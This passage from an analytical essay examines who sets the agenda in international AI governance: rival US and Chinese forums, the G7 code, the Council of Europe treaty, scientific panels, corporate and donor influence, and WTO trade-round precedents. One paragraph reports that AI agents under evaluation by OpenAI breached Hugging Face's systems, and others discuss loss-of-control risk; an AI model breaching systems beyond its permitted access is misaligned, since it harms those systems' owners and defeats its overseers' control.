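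The export programme that Kratsios promoted in New Delhi works country by country. The White House offered to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages and to send Peace Corps volunteers to help governments use the technology. It also announced that a US agency would help develop standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A country that builds its public services on these products will probably adopt many of the standards that come with them, even if diplomats never negotiate those standards.

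### China's two routes

China attended the Bletchley summit, but it also prepared an alternative. A few weeks earlier, in October 2023, it announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a meeting on the Belt and Road, its programme of overseas investment. The initiative calls for all countries to have an equal part in developing and governing AI, and for those that supply AI products abroad to respect the buying country's sovereignty and laws. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that around 40 states, mostly from the Global South, took part in the initiative's workshops, but that nobody has officially published the full list.

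In 2024 the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and a few months later China sponsored one on capacity-building. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Most of the original sponsors of the American text were European and other rich countries, while developing countries sponsored the Chinese one. China and Zambia then led a group of supporters, which Natorski puts at about 80 countries in one passage and about 100 in another.

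China and the United States each prefer to discuss AI in forums where the other has to defend its policies. The UN suits China because most of its members want what China says it is offering. At the Security Council, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American limits on chip exports. In a forum about development, those limits are seen as keeping poor countries from catching up. In Pax Silica, where governments discuss protecting sensitive technology, similar controls are seen as part of the solution and Chinese industrial policy as the problem.

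China frames AI around development, but it also addresses safety. Its action plan of July 2025, published three days after the American one, sought global coordination on risk testing and incident response, according to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, has a section on preventing major global risks and argues for a UN-centred framework. The report is expert advice, not government policy, but Chinese officials would find it hard to object to every discussion of catastrophic risk when their own action plan calls for coordination on risk testing.

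Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. China expects to base the organization in Shanghai. Chinese officials say it would help countries build their own AI capabilities and narrow an "intelligence gap", and they contrast it with an exclusive club.

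China champions the UN but is also the founder of a rival to it. One reason could be that China has only one vote in the General Assembly and little control over who chairs a UN meeting, whereas a founder and host can shape an organisation's staff and programme from the start. The UN also gives Chinese proposals the support of a large majority, while a smaller body could act on them more quickly.

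Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues noted that the signatories in July 2026 included few high-level figures, no Western countries and few African ones, and they saw the event as more about appearances than clear commitments. The small number of African signatories matters most, since the organisation's stated purpose is to help countries that are short of computing power and skills. The organisation also has far fewer signatories (29) than China's capacity-building group at the UN has supporters, which suggests that many governments like the message but are waiting to see what the organisation does.

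These were anonymous remarks at an American think tank event, days after the signing. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank also faced Western doubts and later made large loans, but it had capital to lend. The same participants suggested that China has done more for poorer countries by releasing open-source models than through diplomatic promises. A developer in Nairobi can download such a model without her government signing anything, so a shortage of commitments in Shanghai is weak evidence about China's future influence.

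### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 took up AI well before the summits began. Japan raised the subject with the group's technology ministers in 2016, and Italy and Canada kept it on the agenda during their presidencies. In 2023, when Japan was chair again, the members launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 accepted that different jurisdictions might apply the code in their own ways. A reporting framework followed, in which companies describe how they carry out the code.

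Japan then helped to bring in more countries through the Hiroshima Friends Group, which began in 2024. Its members now include 54 states and the EU, with India, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam among them. They can support the process and take part in its meetings, but seven rich governments had already written the code. When a club admits new members after the drafting is over, it gains support while its founders keep control of the wording.

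In May 2026 officials updated the reporting framework alongside a meeting of G7 technology ministers. A month later the leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process. They discussed AI mainly in connection with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Their most detailed promises were about protecting children, and included age-appropriate systems and action against AI-generated images of sexual abuse.

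Tanner and colleagues do not explain the omission. The American complaint about "codes of conduct" would apply to the Hiroshima code, and the G7 works by consensus, so one member's objection could have kept it out. France also had its own priorities as host, and leaders do not always mention work that ministers are handling. The process is still on the officials' agenda, which may matter more to companies and regulators than a mention by leaders. Child protection, by contrast, became a priority in both Évian and Geneva, perhaps because no government wants to be seen opposing it.

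### What the Council of Europe's treaty covers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, went further and negotiated a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico took part as observer states, along with the Holy See and the EU. Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay also joined the talks. The organisation's mandate had already settled the general subject, but governments still had to decide whose conduct the treaty would cover.

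Governments agreed in 2024 that the treaty would apply to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. Each government must also address the risks from other private companies, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them directly or by taking other measures. Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, provided these respect international law, and national defence is outside its scope.

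This left the treaty's coverage weakest for the companies that build most frontier AI and the agencies most likely to use AI for secret surveillance. Delegates kept both subjects on the agenda and discussed them at length, but then limited governments' obligations. A list of topics from the talks would therefore give a misleading picture of the result.

The most sensitive stage of the negotiations was held in private, without the campaign groups that had been observing. According to Natorski, the United States asked for this because it did not want states' positions made public. The United States was not a member of the organisation and could not have voted on adopting the treaty. It still had influence over the text because other governments wanted its signature, which would be valuable because so many leading AI companies are American. Those who wanted the treaty to cover companies more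 strictly could argue that a treaty that includes the United States is worth less if it requires little of those companies. Their opponents could respond that it can still bind dozens of governments in their own use of AI.

### Can middle powers move the agenda?

The membership figures support the view that a small number of countries dominate the clubs.

| Forum | Who launched it | States taking part | UN members outside it |
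|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | United States | 23, plus the EU | 170 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 | 164 |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | G7 under Japan and Italy | 54, plus the EU | 139 |
| Council of Europe treaty talks | Council of Europe | 57, plus the EU | 137 |

The Pax Silica row uses the count by Tanner and colleagues; Bean gives 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The treaty talks included the Holy See, which is not a UN member. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI compared seven initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, while only the seven G7 countries had joined them all.

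These numbers measure who was present, not who chose the subject. Military AI is the best example of middle powers changing the agenda. The Netherlands hosted a summit on the responsible use of military AI in 2023 and negotiated the joint text before the delegates arrived. South Korea hosted the next summit in 2024 and drafted the outcome text there. The two governments then launched the UN General Assembly resolution that brought the subject into the committee on disarmament. They started in a forum where they could write the text themselves, then took the subject to one open to every country.

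They did so on a subject that Washington was also willing to discuss. The United States had launched its own declaration on military AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Natorski lists Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus among the states that consistently opposed AI resolutions in the General Assembly, but the majority adopted the resolutions anyway.

Costa Rica has used the overlapping forums more fully than most countries. It took part in the Council of Europe's treaty talks without being a member, belongs to the Hiroshima Friends Group and joined Pax Silica in 2026. With Spain, it also led the negotiations that created the UN Dialogue, which went ahead although the United States rejected global governance of AI. This supports the argument that having many forums gives smaller states more openings. But few countries of its size do as much, and the 118 countries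 that had joined nothing by 2024 are probably a better guide to what most poor states can manage.

A middle power that chairs AI talks is still constrained by the preferences of stronger countries. South Korea chaired the talks on the OECD's AI principles, and an official told Natorski that the chairman steered the talks towards a framework that the United States would accept. Canada and France had even more control over the Global Partnership on AI, but members came to resent their dominance, the budget was uncertain and the mandate was unclear. In 2024 the partnership strengthened its ties to the OECD's work on AI.

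In all of these cases, at least one of the two AI superpowers was willing to discuss the subject. It would be harder for a middle power to put a subject on the agenda that both opposed discussing, such as mandatory limits on training frontier models, and none of these governments has done so.

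## How much do scientists, companies and campaign groups shape the agenda?

Scientists, companies and campaigners have no vote in the General Assembly and usually enter other forums only when governments invite them. They can still influence what governments discuss, because governments rely on them for evidence, for descriptions of a problem and sometimes for the idea that a problem exists.

### Two scientific reports

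At the 2023 Bletchley summit, governments agreed to support a shared report on the science of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, became its chair. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) presented the work of 96 experts a few weeks before the Paris summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published a second edition in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

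The resolution that set up the UN Dialogue also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The Panel's first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July.

| | Safety report, 2025 | Safety report, 2026 | UN Panel, 2026 |
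|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bletchley summit | Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Role of governments | 30 nominated advisers | More than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers | General Assembly appointed all 40 authors |
| AI covered | General-purpose AI | General-purpose AI, "emerging risks" only | Mainly general-purpose AI, civil uses only |
| Benefits of AI | Outside the assessment | Outside the assessment | Assessed alongside risks |
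| Loss of control | Own section | Own section | Covered |
| Bias and environmental harm | Own sections | No sections | Covered |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts of the safety report, but Bengio and his writers decide what to do with the comments. By contrast, governments appointed the UN Panel's members, who write its reports, from the Secretary-General's shortlist.

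Some governments used that occasion to try to influence what the Panel would cover as well as who would sit on it, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Once appointed, members had to promise not to take instructions from any government. One of the Panel's eight main findings did concern countries' capacity to influence how AI develops, but the Panel might well have included it without being asked.

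The two bodies also share people. Besides Bengio, four members of the Panel worked on the 2025 safety report as writers or advisers. Amandeep Singh Gill, whom the UN nominated to advise on that report, now coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Agreement between the two bodies about which risks matter is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected bodies would be.

### How the scope settles the list of risks

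Both editions of the safety report cover only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio said in 2025 that the report focused on general-purpose AI because it had advanced particularly fast and researchers understood its risks less well. This focus is a sensible use of experts' time, but it means the range of harms they can consider is set before they look at any evidence.

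The Australian debt scheme and the Dutch benefits algorithm each did one specific job, so they fall outside the safety report's scope, however much harm they did. So do programs that only match faces for the police or only score loan applicants. The report could cover discrimination by a chatbot but not by a welfare system. The absence of welfare algorithms from the report therefore does not show that the experts thought them unimportant.

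The 2026 edition is narrower still, concentrating on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It has eight sections on particular risks, down from thirteen in the 2025 report. It dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy.

Bengio and colleagues explained that rigorous analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN Panel. Britain made much the same argument in 2023, when it left bias to other forums. This time the other forum was better, since the Panel's members come from every region. But the decision was still somewhat risky, because the Panel did not first meet until March 2026, a month after the narrower report came out.

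The Panel covered most of the missing subjects, including discrimination, surveillance, deepfake abuse, and the poor performance of AI in most of the world's languages. But it named general-purpose systems as its main topic, so single-purpose systems still get little attention in both assessments. The resolution's military exclusion also applies to the Panel, so its members left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of some chemical and biological risks.

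### Evidence without recommendations

The Panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This lets governments that want opposite policies accept the same evidence, and it makes unwelcome findings harder to dismiss as lobbying.

It is hard to keep evidence separate from advice, though. The Panel listed ways to close the gaps it found, such as national AI safety institutes and support for local developers. It called a platform based at the UN "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, scientists and frontier companies. It also started from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, and scientists working for another institution might not have done so. Under Entman's definition, a full frame suggests a remedy, and these passages come close to doing that.

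The Panel has a guaranteed audience because it must present its findings at every Dialogue, as the Center on International Cooperation points out. The safety report's audience depends more on each summit host. But having an audience has not ensured that governments take up either body of findings. Bengio's 2025 report had a section on loss of control, but the statement that governments adopted in Paris a few weeks later did not mention it. The Panel reported in July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, but safety was missing from the areas of convergence that the Dialogue's co-chairs then drew up.

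Events can also move a subject up the scientists' own agenda. In July the Panel planned shorter briefs on pressing issues and gave the environment and child safety as examples. The first, published in September, was on loss of human control, as the United Nations announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem onto the agenda. The Panel had said it would respond to issues as they arose, but a body that works this way will tend to take up a dramatic breach before a slow problem such as data centres' use of water.

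### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the Panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden questioned how outsiders could tell that the Panel was independent (*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). The Panel's report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but does not give the amounts, any conditions or the members' personal interests. The critics stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They wanted detailed declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding.

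They also objected that the Panel had smoothed over disagreement, although documenting disagreement is part of its mandate. The report expresses "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point, but it does not show who disagreed about what.

Their most important complaint for the agenda was that it was unclear why the Panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk. They noted that this focus matched the research of some of its most prominent members. The complaint seems only partly right. Most of the Panel's eight main findings are about concentration of power, unequal access, languages, public information and human rights, and its executive summary describes deepfake abuse and harm to mental health before catastrophe. But the complaint about method holds, because the Panel did not explain how it chose those findings or decided how much space to give each.

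Oweke, who used to negotiate for a bloc of 134 developing countries, observes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments left the Panel's procedures undefined in the resolution, unlike those of the equivalent panels on climate and biodiversity. On climate, governments approve the scientists' summary line by line, which gives them direct influence over the wording. Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether the AI Panel faced a similar process. The Panel's report had already partly answered this question by stating that members had full discretion over its content.

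The nearest thing to a reply on personal and financial interests came in September. After investigating links between the Panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, Ahmed (2026) reported the UN's acknowledgement in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to favour a company but doesn't show that they did, and the Panel's brief that same week concerned a serious failure at OpenAI.

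### What 272 experts ranked highest

The two reports describe risks, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to rank them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries.

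The experts considered 24 categories of risk, which members of the same research team had helped distil from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. For each category they knew about, they divided 100 points among five possible levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

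| Category | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new safeguards are added |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to deploy) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The first and fifth categories differ by only 0.05 of a point, so it is safer to treat the five as a group than as a ranking. The order also depended on the question. When the researchers asked every expert to name the three risks that worried them most, disinformation and "loss of consensus reality" joined the top five, while competitive dynamics and false information dropped out. No category was chosen by much more than a quarter of the panel. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure and twentieth by severity.

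The results fit poorly with a debate that sets catastrophic risks against present harms. The experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. They then rated the same risks assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce them. The five that stayed above 10 per cent were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Environmental harm was at 12 per cent, the same as dangerous capabilities, although the safety report had just dropped its section on environmental harm.

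Some of this comes from the definition. A risk counted as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, and economic losses can reach that level without anyone dying. An expert thinking about lost jobs could therefore give the same answer as one thinking about a pandemic.

Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more than their colleagues, and 79 per cent of those surveyed came from Europe or North America. They rated severity only in their own fields, where their concern may be highest, and some categories had as few as 34 raters. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

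The study is also not a fully independent check on the scientific reports, because its long list of co-authors, many of whom took part as experts, includes six writers of the 2026 safety report and a member of the UN Panel. It does add an explicit ranking of priorities and data that anyone can reanalyse.

### Companies in the room and companies in the text

Company executives joined the G7 leaders for lunch in Évian in June 2026. Executives also sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, which is linked to the UN's yearly AI for Good summit. Companies took part in the smaller session at Bletchley and in the working group on governance before the Paris summit.

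These are good opportunities to persuade people but poor evidence that a company changed anything, because a lunch produces no draft to compare with the final declaration. To show that a company shaped a text, we would want a record of what it asked for and a later change in the wording.

The scientific reports show a middle stage, where companies comment but others write the text. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, reviewed the 2026 safety report, as did about 30 civil-society and research organisations. The writers used their comments where they thought it appropriate. For the UN Panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a separate advisory council for industry and no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. The General Assembly went further and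 appointed company employees as full members, including researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity and are a small share of the 40 members.

One of the better-documented cases of influence over wording comes from the European Union. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before, arguing that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 model should not automatically count as "high risk" under the EU's planned AI law. The draft that the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not automatically classify them as high risk and gave their makers a shorter list of duties. This does not prove that OpenAI caused the change, because other large companies had lobbied for similar changes and some lawmakers may have agreed with them on the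 merits.

Evidence of this kind is scarcer in the international forums. Companies gained most clearly when the British government used their word "frontier", but at the UN they lost the chance to endorse the declaration once planned for 2027.

Companies may have more influence over what scientists can find out. The UN Panel wrote that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the Panel itself relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Similarly, the Panel could not say much about AI's environmental impact because there is no standard way to measure and report it. When a company publishes tests of dangerous capabilities but little about its energy use, scientific reports can cover the capabilities more easily than the energy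 use, whether or not the company intends this.

### Do firms talk about catastrophe to avoid regulation?

Some critics think warnings about distant disasters serve the companies that issue them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, calls such warnings "free advertising" because they make the companies' products seem powerful. He also argues that the Panel's definition of AI hides the people who make it. A stronger charge is that companies use distant risks to steer governments away from regulating what they do now.

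Their lobbying supports part of this. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. OpenAI had been asking the EU to regulate its existing models less strictly.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of very expensive models to guard against mass-casualty attacks and similar disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which is evidence against the idea that companies wanted governments to regulate only catastrophic risks. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

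A simpler explanation for both episodes is that most large developers resist binding rules that would apply to them, whichever risk the rules address. The companies also differ from one another, as Anthropic's position on the California bill shows. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) similarly found a broad range of positions in 14 texts written by executives from 2017 to 2025, and those positions moved further apart after ChatGPT's release.

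He also found that executives often acknowledged a risk to introduce a proposal for more technology, a tactic that the charge of distraction doesn't cover. This keeps the danger on the agenda and presents the company as the remedy. With only 14 texts, the study can show that the pattern exists among prominent executives, but not how it affects governments.

### How a cause finds a campaign

Most grievances never reach the agendas of campaign groups. The American political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) and found that a few large, well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, largely decide which causes other groups take up. Smaller groups, donors and governments treat an issue as serious once one of these organisations adopts it, while an issue they all decline usually makes little progress.

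When campaign groups decide whether to take up a problem, they consider how severe it is, whether it fits their mandate, whether another group already works on it, whether it would compete with a current campaign, and whether the person bringing it seems credible. They do not want to preserve the status quo, but their refusal can keep an issue off the agenda just as a government's can.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, were one of her cases. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, was publicly warning about them by 2007. In 2009 he and three other academics founded a committee to press for limits. For several years the big organisations mostly stayed away. The weapons did not yet exist in the form the academics feared, and many campaigners thought the subject sounded like science fiction.

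Human Rights Watch then took up the cause and in November 2012 published a report calling for a ban. In April 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and by the end of that year governments had agreed to hold talks on the subject. The academics' argument had changed little since 2009, which supports Carpenter's view that the issue advanced because a large organisation adopted it.

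But American drone strikes had also drawn attention to remote warfare, and campaigners had won their treaty against cluster munitions, which freed some of them for a new cause. Human Rights Watch may have been responding to changes that would have helped the academics anyway.

The case shows why "speculative" shouldn't be treated as a neutral description. In 2025 the organisers of the Paris summit used "science fiction" to describe what they wanted to leave behind, much as campaigners had once used the phrase to describe autonomous weapons. People who decide what a forum discusses can use it to dismiss a subject without examining the evidence, though not every risk that sounds like science fiction will become real.

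### Who pays for the argument?

Large donors can play a part similar to Carpenter's organisations, because a cause without staff rarely lasts. In AI policy, the debate about donors has centred on Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has paid for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 Politico reported that it was also funding an organisation that placed AI fellows in US congressional offices and federal agencies.

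Critics said that one donor's worries were crowding out subjects like bias and copyright in policymaking. They also said that the licensing rules some grantees favoured could protect leading companies from smaller rivals, and that the donors had financial links to those companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Defenders replied that Congress has few technical staff, that the fellows work for their host offices and not for the donor, and that technology companies spend much more on lobbying. They also argued that philanthropy has to fund work on dangers that would fall mostly on other people, because businesses have little reason to pay for it.

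Both sides have a point, and the amounts spent will not settle the question alone. Placing staff can matter more than its cost suggests, because the person who drafts a memo chooses its subjects. But an official who already cares about a risk may be more likely to ask for a fellow who studies it.

Knowing who funded a piece of work is also an unreliable guide to what it argues. Omidyar's fund helped to pay for the UN Panel and has also given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published both Salvaggio and the Umeå critics. Those critics disclosed that they had received grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, and that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. It would be more useful to know whether a funder's grantees ever publish conclusions the funder dislikes.

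### What happens when someone emails a legislator

Most evidence about advocates' influence comes from cases like these, where several things change at once. To reduce this problem, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment with a think tank. They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and randomly chose which message each office received.

Some offices got a basic message about the organisation, while others got expert information about AI or a story about its effects. The researchers then measured engagement, such as whether anyone followed the links or signed up for a webinar. Expert information and stories were about equally effective, each raising engagement by roughly 30 per cent or more compared with the basic message.

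Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the difference in engagement is very likely due to the content. This is stronger causal evidence than the history of any campaign can offer. But few people respond to unsolicited emails, so even a 30 per cent relative increase may amount to a small number of offices. A click is also much weaker evidence of influence than a bill, and it may have come from an aide.

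The result applies only partly to international forums. A state legislator can introduce a bill alone, so one interested office may be enough to put a subject on the agenda, whereas a diplomat needs other governments to agree first. An advocate in Geneva may also have to persuade a diplomat's ministry before the diplomat can act.

The experiment probably applies best to small delegations that have no AI specialist and are still deciding what they want. An outside group's briefing may be their main source of information on a subject. Larger delegations, which do more of the drafting, weigh the same briefing against the views of ministries and companies.

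## What did agenda control do in trade negotiations?

Governments have bargained over trade together since 1947, long enough for researchers to compare what countries asked for with what they got. Trade also produces data on tariffs and flows of goods and services, which declarations on AI mostly don't produce. The first common rules were the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The World Trade Organization (WTO) took them over in 1995 and now has 166 members.

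Those members have equal votes but have used them only once, to admit Ecuador in 1995. They soon decided that vote had been a mistake (Wolfe and Ungphakorn 2025, *On the Rocks*). Otherwise they decide by consensus, and a member that stays silent or misses the meeting counts as agreeing.

### How a trade round works

For decades, negotiators made most new trade rules in "rounds", talks on many subjects that went on for years. Ministers opened a round by adopting a declaration that listed the subjects. Each subject then went to a negotiating group, whose chair wrote drafts. In the Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, and the Doha Round, which began in 2001, governments treated the result as a "single undertaking". *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (Wolfe, 2008) explains that, under the Doha declaration, all the subjects move forward together, nothing is final until everything is, and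 no new rule takes effect for one member before it takes effect for all.

A trade deal that combines several subjects into one package can help everyone. In the Uruguay Round, developing countries accepted rules on intellectual property and got lower barriers to their textiles. But whoever decides what goes into the package can also tie an unpopular subject to a popular one.

More than a hundred WTO delegations cannot draft a text together, so much of the bargaining happens in the "Green Room", meetings of up to about 20 ambassadors in the Director-General's meeting room. *Power Politics in the WTO* (Kwa 2003) draws on almost thirty interviews, most of them with trade officials from developing countries. One negotiator said the usual guests were the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada (the "Quad"), several smaller rich economies, and larger developing countries such as Brazil, India and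 Egypt. Until shortly before then, the poorest countries were not invited. The group settled its final positions and took them to a formal meeting, where other delegations found it hard to reopen the debate.

A country outside the room could still object. B. L. Das, a former Indian ambassador to GATT whom Kwa quotes, explained why few did. Negotiators often resist almost to the end. Then their ministers at home come under pressure, or every other country gives in, and the negotiators "remain sullenly silent". Refusing would cause immediate political damage, while the burden of the new obligation is years away.

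Most of Kwa's interviewees were anonymous, and the campaign group that published her work, Focus on the Global South, wanted to discredit the process. But Wolfe, a trade scholar, and Ungphakorn, a former WTO official, also call it naive to think that consensus protects the smallest members from power, even though they consider small meetings essential for difficult negotiations. At a retreat in 2024, WTO ambassadors accepted that they needed Green Rooms but thought the meetings could be more open and representative. Almost everyone agrees that a small group does the drafting, but they disagree about who gets in and how much the others can change afterwards.

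### The power play

Any member could block a decision, yet the results followed the wishes of two members, the United States and the European Community (EC), the EU's predecessor. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by Richard Steinberg, an American law professor who had worked for the US trade representative, offered an explanation. When governments bargain within the rules, each can refuse, so the result has to leave all of them better off. At other times they use power that has nothing to do with the rules, such as the size of their markets. Steinberg found that governments opened trade rounds by bargaining within the rules and closed them by using power. Because the binding obligations appear at the close, the United States and the EC dominated the agenda throughout.

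His main evidence is the end of the Uruguay Round. Many developing countries did not want the new agreements on intellectual property, services and investment. They could refuse these agreements and keep their export markets, because GATT's *most-favoured-nation* rule obliged members to charge one another the lowest tariffs they charged anyone.

In late spring 1990, American officials began building support inside their own government for a plan some of them called "the power play". EC negotiators agreed to back it that October, according to a passage from Steinberg that Beder quotes in *Uruguay Round Negotiations*. As Steinberg describes the plan in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009), the United States and the EC would withdraw from the 1947 agreement and sign a new one with the same substance, GATT 1994. Their promises under the new agreement would cover only countries that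 accepted the WTO's whole package. Any country that refused would lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a worse status quo lets the proposer get more. The United States and the EC could worsen the status quo themselves, which is why Steinberg thought a consensus might leave some countries worse off than before. A government can sensibly sign a text it likes less than the old rules if those rules are about to become worthless. The package went through almost whole. In *The Transformation of World Trade*, Pauwelyn (2005) counted more than thirty WTO agreements, all but two binding on every member.

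Wolfe reports two accounts of the package's origin besides Steinberg's. Some people trace it to 1986, when Brazil and India led a group that wanted to keep services out of GATT and negotiators needed a way around them. Others say it took shape in 1991, because a joint system for settling disputes seemed to need a single organisation. All three accounts could be partly true. Tidy design is a less convincing explanation for the withdrawal from the old GATT, which took away the alternative to accepting the package.

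The United States and the EC did not get everything they wanted. The Americans began by demanding an end to farm subsidies but settled for far less, largely because the EC wanted to keep its own. The two powers controlled the agenda together, and their control was most effective on subjects where they agreed.

Steinberg also explained why powerful states put up with a consensus rule. To reach consensus, governments have to reveal what they cannot accept, which is what the people writing the proposals need to know. The rule also lets everyone keep speaking of states as equals, a practice he called "organized hypocrisy".

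### How patents became a trade subject

Intellectual property already had a forum in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. In the early 1980s developing countries were using WIPO to seek looser patent obligations, and its treaties gave governments no practical way to punish one another for breaches. Companies that wanted stricter rules therefore had good reason to take the issue to GATT, where a country that refused such rules could lose export sales of other goods.

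In *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), the American political scientist Susan Sell traced what those companies did. In 1986 the heads of twelve American firms, including Pfizer, IBM and Merck, formed the Intellectual Property Committee. They won over business federations in Europe and Japan, and in 1988 the three groups published a joint proposal for a GATT agreement, much of which reappeared in the final text. The companies also changed how people described the problem. Copying a foreign medicine was legal in India, but the companies called it piracy and said it contributed to America's trade deficit. Sell thought timing helped them too, because the US government was already anxious about losing ground to foreign competitors and might have been less receptive in another decade.

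The legal scholar Peter Drahos put more weight on the order in which countries saw the text. In his account, the United States, the EC and Japan settled the main points among themselves and then brought in other countries in stages, so each wider group saw a more finished draft.

Washington also applied pressure outside the talks. Beder, a critic of the process, describes American trade retaliation against South Korea and Brazil before the round began, and losses of millions of dollars for Mexico, Thailand and India while it was under way. At the end of 1991 the head of GATT, Arthur Dunkel, put forward a complete draft that included the disputed agreements. Until then, countries could block the new proposals by withholding consensus, but now a country that wanted to change the draft needed consensus to do so.

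Hundreds of thousands of Indian farmers protested against patents on seeds, but the draft survived. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, requires WTO members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. Members that fail to do so can face trade retaliation. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and India's extension for medicine patents ended in 2005.

The economist Phillip McCalman calculated in 2001 that the stricter patent rules would move large sums between countries and that the United States would gain the most. The World Bank updated his figures in its *Global Economic Prospects* for 2002, estimating that the United States would gain about $19 billion a year, while South Korea would lose about $15 billion, China $5 billion and India just under $1 billion. These figures cover payments to patent holders if governments fully enforce the rules. They leave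 out any extra research or investment that stronger patents might bring, which is the main argument for having them.

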